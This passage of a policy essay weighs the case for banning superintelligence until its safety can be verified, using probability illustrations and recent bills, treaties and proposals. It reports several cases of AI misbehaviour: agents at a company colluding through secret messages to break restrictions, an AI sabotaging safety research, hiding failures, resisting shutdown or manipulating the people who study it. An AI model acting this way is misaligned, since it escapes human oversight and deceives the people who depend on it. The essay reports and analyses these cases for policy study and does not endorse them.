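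The speed of progress also matters. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's figures imply that the past year brought roughly two years of progress at the old pace. If it takes a year to investigate a failure and change the industry's practices, the technology will now advance about twice as far in that time as it would have before.

### Evidence that only the finished system can provide

Some evidence about an AI becomes available only after people start using it. In February 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. For example, the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed anyway because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release,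 including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

Waiting for this kind of evidence did no harm because the model was not capable enough to be dangerous in that way, but waiting would be a terrible way to find out whether a superintelligence was safe.

If the only evidence of a superintelligence's safety came from relying on it, verifying its safety beforehand would be impossible in principle. But a proof about a design does not require running the system. Developers could also build a system and study it in isolation before relying on it, though this is risky if the system might escape or manipulate the people studying it.

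Another option is to advance in small steps. If developers predicted each new model's failure rate from the previous models, and ten predictions in a row were accurate, they would have some reason to trust the eleventh prediction. They would lose that reason if the eleventh model were the first that could hide its failures, and they could not tell from the ten earlier successes whether it was.

### Could AI close the gap?

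AI might speed up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because such a system could also work on safety and alignment.

But speeding up both kinds of research equally would not change which one finishes first. Suppose superintelligence would take 8 years without AI's help and verification would take 20. If AI doubles the speed of both, they take 4 years and 10. The wait between superintelligence and verification falls from 12 years to 6, which helps if people are willing to wait. For both to arrive together, AI would have to speed up verification research 2.5 times as much as capability research. In the illustration with doubling times, doubling both speeds would make the gap reach a ratio of 8 after one year instead of two.

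It isn't clear which kind of research AI will help more. Reinforcement learning has worked best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so AI should be especially useful for writing proofs of safety. It has worked less well where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff did not consider any of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI may therefore take over writing proofs before it can help much in deciding what to prove.

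This weakness might not last long. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Capabilities research also needs judgement, for example to choose a new direction, so poor judgement slows down both capabilities and safety research.

The AI that does the safety research would itself be unverified. Lifland and colleagues don't think companies are on track to align an automated AI researcher, and they warn that using a misaligned one to build its successors would put people in "an extremely bad position". Such an AI could do excellent work on capabilities and subtly bad work on safety. People would notice poor capability research when the next model performed badly, but might not notice a gap in a safety test.

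The plan to use AI to close the gap is much stronger for problems that people can state precisely. People can accept a formal proof from an AI they don't trust, but not its opinion that a set of tests is thorough. Developers could give questions that call for judgment to an older AI that is too weak to do serious harm, if it is capable enough to answer them.

OpenAI writes that whether to proceed must depend on the ability to preserve human control and on informed democratic choices. If safety research fell behind, following that principle would mean slowing down or stopping.

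### What would a pause change?

A pause in capability research could let verification catch up, as long as safety research continued. In the illustration with doubling times, after two years AI can do tasks 8 times as long as those people can verify. If capability stopped growing then, verification would catch up in another two years. A six-month pause would only reduce the ratio from 8 to about 4.8.

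Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States could pause alone for roughly six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They thought a pause by both countries, without worldwide enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before another competitor reached the same level. They therefore propose a worldwide halt that would restrict large training runs and research leading towards superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI, presumably including for safety research.

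A pause by the most careful developer alone could increase the danger. Suppose that developer is in the lead, and its superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing would cut this to 5%, but a careless rival might overtake it, and the rival's superintelligence would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the rival has an even chance of overtaking, the overall risk is 22.5%, compared with 20% without the pause. The pause reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of overtaking is below about 43%.

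This is a good argument against some pauses, but it doesn't apply to one that also stops the rival. Brinsa writes that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the whole industry to slow down. Lifland and colleagues would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

Scher and colleagues propose a halt, but acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it and that it would mean giving up useful AI capabilities. They also warn that delay makes a halt harder to enforce, since AI hardware could spread and AI could start improving itself rapidly. People who wait until they are sure they need a halt may no longer be able to carry it out.

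### Illustration: 20 years without success

Suppose a worldwide halt lasts 20 years, and at the end nobody can verify that a superintelligence is safe. The limit might be permanent, or it might be temporary but last longer than 20 years. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each.

Let q be the probability, at the start, that the limit is permanent. If it is temporary, suppose people have a constant chance of removing it, at a rate of h a year. The probability that it is still there after t years is then e^(−ht). If it is permanent, it is certain to be still there. After t years without success, the probability that the limit is permanent is

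q / (q + (1 − q)e^(−ht))

If q is 0.2, h is 0.1 and t is 20, then e^(−ht) is about 0.135, and the probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.135), or about 0.65.

| Years without success | Probability that the limit is permanent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 0.93 |

The probability never reaches 1, so waiting can't prove that the limit is permanent. This is a problem for any ban meant to last until verification succeeds, because its supporters may never learn whether success is possible.

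The result also depends heavily on h, the yearly rate at which a temporary gap closes. A temporary gap takes ten years to close on average if h is 0.1, and 50 years if h is 0.02. At the lower rate, 20 years without success raise the probability that the gap is permanent only from 0.20 to 0.27. The rate depends partly on how many people work on the problem and what tools they have. If a halt also ended safety research, h would be close to 0, and the failure to find a method would be almost no evidence that the gap is permanent.

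The formula also leaves out partial progress. If people learned to verify larger and larger networks during the 20 years, they would have reason to think the limit was temporary, even if they could not yet verify a superintelligence.

Comte's claim about the composition of stars stood for 24 years before Kirchhoff refuted it. At the end of that period, someone applying the same values of q and h would have been about 73% sure that Comte was right.

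## Which premises of the case for prohibition rest on which kind of limit?

People who want to ban superintelligence until somebody can verify that it is safe may never find out whether verification is possible. Whether that undermines their case depends on what it assumes. Its premises are that an unsafe superintelligence could do irreversible harm (premise 1), that nobody should therefore build one without first showing that it is safe (premise 2), and that nobody can show this in advance (premise 3). Premise 3 can mean "never" (3a) or "not yet" (3b).

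### Could the harm be irreversible?

Premise 1 is about what a superintelligence could do. Its truth doesn't depend on how well people can check AI, so it rests on neither kind of limit.

Supporters of a ban often point to recent incidents. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

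Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, discussed that summer's incidents in a statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). They all happened during testing or development, and Narayan thinks existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them.

These incidents are evidence that developers can lose control of an AI temporarily, but not that they could lose it permanently, because people recovered from them. Premise 1 also requires the claim that an AI far more capable than people could stop them from regaining control. Anyone who rejects that claim can reject the argument without taking a position on verification.

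### How much risk is acceptable?

Premise 2 requires builders to show that a superintelligence is safe, but not how safe. Let *a* be the highest probability of catastrophe that people would accept. One simple way to choose *a* is to compare what they could gain with what they could lose. If success would bring a gain G, catastrophe would bring a loss L, and the probability of catastrophe is p, then building is better on average than never building if

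(1 − p)G > pL, which means that p < G/(G + L)

| Size of the loss compared with the gain | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| 10 times | About 9% |
| 1,000 times | About 0.1% |
| 1 billion times | About one in a billion |
| Infinite | 0 |

How large the loss is compared with the gain depends on things that no theorem about computation determines, such as how much people care about the generations who would never be born if humanity died out.

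Some people also reject this kind of averaging because the gamble involves everyone's lives and most people haven't agreed to it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the Sanders-Casar bill, says that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). This objection to the gamble could hold even if people knew the odds exactly.

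The formula compares building with never building, but waiting can be better than both. Suppose the loss is five times the gain, which makes *a* about 17%, and the risk today is 10%. With the gain counted as 1, building now is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If waiting a year would cut the risk to 8% but forgo 2% of the gain, waiting is worth 0.92 − 0.08 × 5 − 0.02 = 0.5. Someone can therefore support a temporary ban even if they consider today's risk acceptable, as long as waiting reduces it fast enough.

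### The same theorems, different advice

Let *r* be the lowest upper limit that people can establish on the probability of catastrophe before they rely on a system. Premise 3b is that *r* is above *a* today, and premise 3a is that it always will be. So whether 3a is true depends partly on *a*, and the choice of *a* is a judgement about risk.

Yampolskiy concludes from the impossibility of complete safety that nobody should build a general superintelligence. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, starts from many of the same results, including Gödel's theorem, Löb's theorem and the halting problem. Haider defines complete control as the ability to predict an AI's actions fully and to ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario, and gives five reasons why nobody can have it:

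- Some orders, such as "disobey this order", contradict themselves.
- Nobody can write down all of morality as a set of rules.
- An AI might resist shutdown, or build successors that do.
- A system cannot in general prove that its own reasoning is sound.
- No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program will do harm.

These reasons vary in strength. For example, developers can avoid giving self-contradictory orders, but the difficulty of writing down morality could affect any AI that gives people advice.

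But Haider recommends abandoning absolute control as a goal and accepting "a small but non-zero error rate". Developers would monitor AI systems while they run, keep people involved in decisions and use formal verification where it helps.

The theorems show at most that *r* can never reach 0. Yampolskiy sets *a* at 0 because he thinks there is no such thing as partial safety when human existence is at stake, so 3a follows. Haider accepts some risk, so 3a doesn't follow. If *a* were one in a million, somebody would have to show that *r* can never fall below one in a million, and nobody has done that.

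Haider's advice also assumes that people can reduce the risk to a manageable level, which the theorems don't show. A system that nobody can control perfectly might have a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe or a 50% chance. Haider doesn't estimate what error rate people could achieve or say what rate they should accept.

Yampolskiy and Haider disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Haider's advice applies if somebody builds a superintelligence, and Haider hopes that early warnings will keep people from rushing to build one. Someone could consistently support a ban and prepare to manage the risk in case the ban failed.

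### Banning it for now or for good

If *r* is above *a* today, premise 2 rules out building a superintelligence today, whatever happens later. A ban that lasts until somebody shows that a superintelligence is safe applies the same test every day, so it never needs more than 3b. A permanent ban that rests only on verification needs 3a, because if people could show in 2060 that a superintelligence met the standard in premise 2, the argument would give no reason to forbid it.

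| Type of ban | If people eventually learn to show safety | If they never do |
|---|---|---|
| Until somebody shows safety | Ends when they do | Never ends |
| For a fixed term | Could end too early or too late | Ends anyway |
| No end date | Lasts until lawmakers repeal it | Lasts until lawmakers repeal it |

People can also support a permanent ban for reasons unrelated to verification. They might think a superintelligence would concentrate power or leave people without work even if it obeyed its owners perfectly. In Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary" as well as dangerous.

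Another reason is distrust of whoever would decide that a system was safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects companies to work hard to satisfy any condition for relaxing a ban, whether or not this serves the condition's purpose. Suppose companies submit 1,000 designs, of which 100 are safe, and a regulator approves all the safe ones and 5% of the others. Of the 145 designs approved, 45 would be unsafe, which is almost a third.

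A ban with no exceptions would avoid those mistakes even if 3a were false. But the regulator's error rate is a contingent limit, since better tools could reduce it. This argument supports a ban for as long as regulators make such mistakes, which may be a long time.

### What the proposals would require

The October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition that should not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Scientists could reach a consensus without a proof, so the first condition leaves them to decide what evidence is good enough. Public buy-in is separate from safety, so the ban would continue if the public didn't want a superintelligence, even if every scientist considered it safe.

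Supporters of the Statement give different reasons for it, some of which Hardin collects. The AI researcher Stuart Russell says the Statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to first work out how to design AI that is "fundamentally incapable of harming people", a standard that no car or aircraft meets. The actor Stephen Fry says that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control, which is close to 3a. They can all support the Statement because a conditional ban makes sense on either reading of premise 3.

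MIRI's draft agreement for a worldwide halt also sets conditions for ending it. Finke quotes three: an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence), strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that develops AI with due caution. The argument requires only 3b, however long the halt lasts.

The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The maximum penalties would be 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

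The permanent part would need 3a if verification were the only reason for it, but its supporters mostly talk about the present. Sanders says the leaders of AI companies admit they don't fully understand the technology. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer, calls a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future". In November, Casar suggested a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. The bill would apply "until we have better control on the situation", according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

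The bill also covers more than the term "superintelligence" usually does. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, applies the term to any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. An AI that only matched people might be much easier to predict and understand than one that greatly outperformed them. The case for permanently banning such AI would therefore rest on 3a in cases where 3a is harder to defend.

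In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, written by the campaign group ControlAI, on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's May draft would make it a crime to develop, deploy or operate a superintelligence, punishable by up to life in prison. The draft has no end date and no exception for a system shown to be safe. A court deciding whether a developer had been reckless would consider extra precautions the developer had taken to avoid creating a superintelligence, but not precautions for managing one.

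However, the draft's definition may exclude an AI whose abilities are provably limited. It covers an AI that "can cause serious damage" to national security because it is able to neutralise, get around or undermine the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. If engineers proved that a system could only fill a water tank, a court might decide that the ban didn't apply. Proving that an AI did not have the goal of causing damage would not help its developers, because the definition concerns what the AI can do.

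The bill before Parliament uses an almost identical definition, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. Sobel, introducing the bill in a speech that Pinsent Masons also reports, said that nobody "knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control", which supports 3b, but also called such an AI "a force so uncontrollable" that it would endanger the country's security, which sounds more like 3a.

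| Proposal | What would end the ban | What the ban needs if verification is the only reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Scientific consensus and public support | "Not yet" |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Consensus on alignment methods, controls on misuse and a monitored global project | "Not yet" |
| Sanders-Casar bill: other advanced AI | A federal agency with rules and model reviews | "Not yet" |
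| Sanders-Casar bill: superintelligence | Repeal | "Never" |
| ControlAI's draft bill | Repeal | "Never" |

We can't tell from the last column what the sponsors believe. Most laws have no end date, though lawmakers don't usually think the reasons for them will last forever. Congress or the British Parliament could repeal a "permanent" ban like any other law. A treaty would be harder to undo, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a treaty with no provision for ending can still end if every party agrees.

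If lawmakers do nothing, a fixed-term ban ends, while a ban with no end date continues. Someone who thought the limit on verifying safety was temporary could still prefer a ban with no end date, so that it wouldn't lapse if the legislature deadlocked.

### What opponents say

The British government told the press in September that Sobel's bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill. Parliament set the second reading for 13 November, but bills from individual MPs rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was looking at narrower measures against national security risks.

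Narayan's statement gives some idea of the government's reasons, though it came the day before Sobel introduced the bill and does not mention it. Narayan wants Britain to benefit from the most advanced AI, and argues that no country can deal with the risks alone because companies develop and use AI across borders. This is a good reason to doubt that a British ban would be enough, but not an argument against a worldwide ban, which ControlAI's draft would require the government to seek.

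Narayan accepts that AI could pose a significant risk to the public if its capabilities advanced faster than the means of controlling it, and wants to invest in both capabilities and control. This plan treats the gap between the two as contingent. It is reasonable if people can close the gap before anyone builds a superintelligence, but investment alone doesn't stop anyone from building one too early.

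In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" between governments. Its aims include ensuring that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it goes wrong and step in. It also aims for developers to be open about risks and for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage them. Burnham also wants nations to agree that humans must "always retain control over AI systems".

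If 3a is true, that principle could lead to the same result as Sobel's bill. Governments that required developers to demonstrate permanent human control could never approve a superintelligence. The compact would allow superintelligence only if people could learn to show that they would stay in control, or if governments accepted less than a demonstration.

In the United States, the magazine Reason objects that the Sanders-Casar bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The bill would ban any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that could lead to superintelligence. One of the six traits is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors have said that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI. The criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

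This is a serious objection, because premises 1 to 3 are about superintelligence and don't justify a ban on AI whose safety people can already check. A ban on precursors needs an extra premise, that developers can't reliably stop just short of superintelligence. They might misjudge how close they were, or a permitted AI might quickly help someone build a forbidden one. Better measurements could remove the first problem, so it is a contingent limit. The second could remain even with perfect measurements, but a rule about how people use AI in research might address it without a ban on the AI itself.

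### Conditions for ending a ban

Supporters of a temporary ban have to decide what would end it. Finke reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer. None set out criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly explain how a country can leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

Finke considers an agreement that caps the computing power anyone may use to train an AI and raises the cap in steps as conditions are met. A good condition would reflect the level of risk, and everyone would be able to tell when it had been met. The table shows how Finke rates some options.

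| Condition for relaxing the limits | How well it reflects the real risk | How easy it is to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High |
| Enough progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium |

A fixed end date is simple, but AI companies could spend the time preparing to race ahead when the agreement expired. An absence of incidents would be little evidence about the safety of the more powerful AI that the agreement had kept people from building, and someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could cause incidents on purpose.

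Progress in safety research is a better guide to the risk, but someone has to decide how much progress is enough. Finke suggests, among other things, requiring an AI that produces no harmful output when paid testers attack it. In an earlier trial, testers spent 3,000 hours on one system, and no tester got it to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. So whether a system met the condition would depend heavily on who tested it and for how long.

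Another option is to require provable guarantees. If 3a is true because nobody can ever prove that a superintelligence is safe, no superintelligence could meet that condition. A ban that governments meant to be temporary would then last until they changed the condition or abandoned the agreement.

Even if a proof of safety is impossible, a condition that requires only expert consensus could still be met. Experts might wrongly believe they had a proof, or they might decide that weaker evidence was enough. If premise 2 requires proof, the ban would then end without the evidence needed to justify ending it. But if premise 2 requires only that the risk be low, the experts could be right to end the ban without a proof.

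Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also leave with four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, for example if a country outside the agreement was about to catch up. Finke chose four months partly because the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took roughly that long.

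This plan avoids committing countries to a condition that nobody can meet, but the agreement could end long before anyone can verify a superintelligence. At the rate assumed for the 20-year halt, 0.1 a year, the chance of closing a temporary gap within five years is about 39%. The two-year extension would raise it to only about 50%. If verification takes decades, as MIRI's proposal allows for, countries would have to renew the agreement many times.

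Finke suggests a condition for relaxing the limits, which is provable safety for a class of AI systems that would bring a significant fraction of the economic benefits of unrestricted AI. People might be able to meet that condition even if 3a is true, because the class doesn't have to include superintelligence. Governments could then allow those systems while continuing to ban superintelligence.

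Finke also thinks restrictions may never need relaxing if they ban particular dangerous abilities instead of limiting computing power. An agreement could, for example, ban any AI that can copy itself without human help. But nobody has yet defined levels of ability precisely enough to keep companies from finding loopholes.
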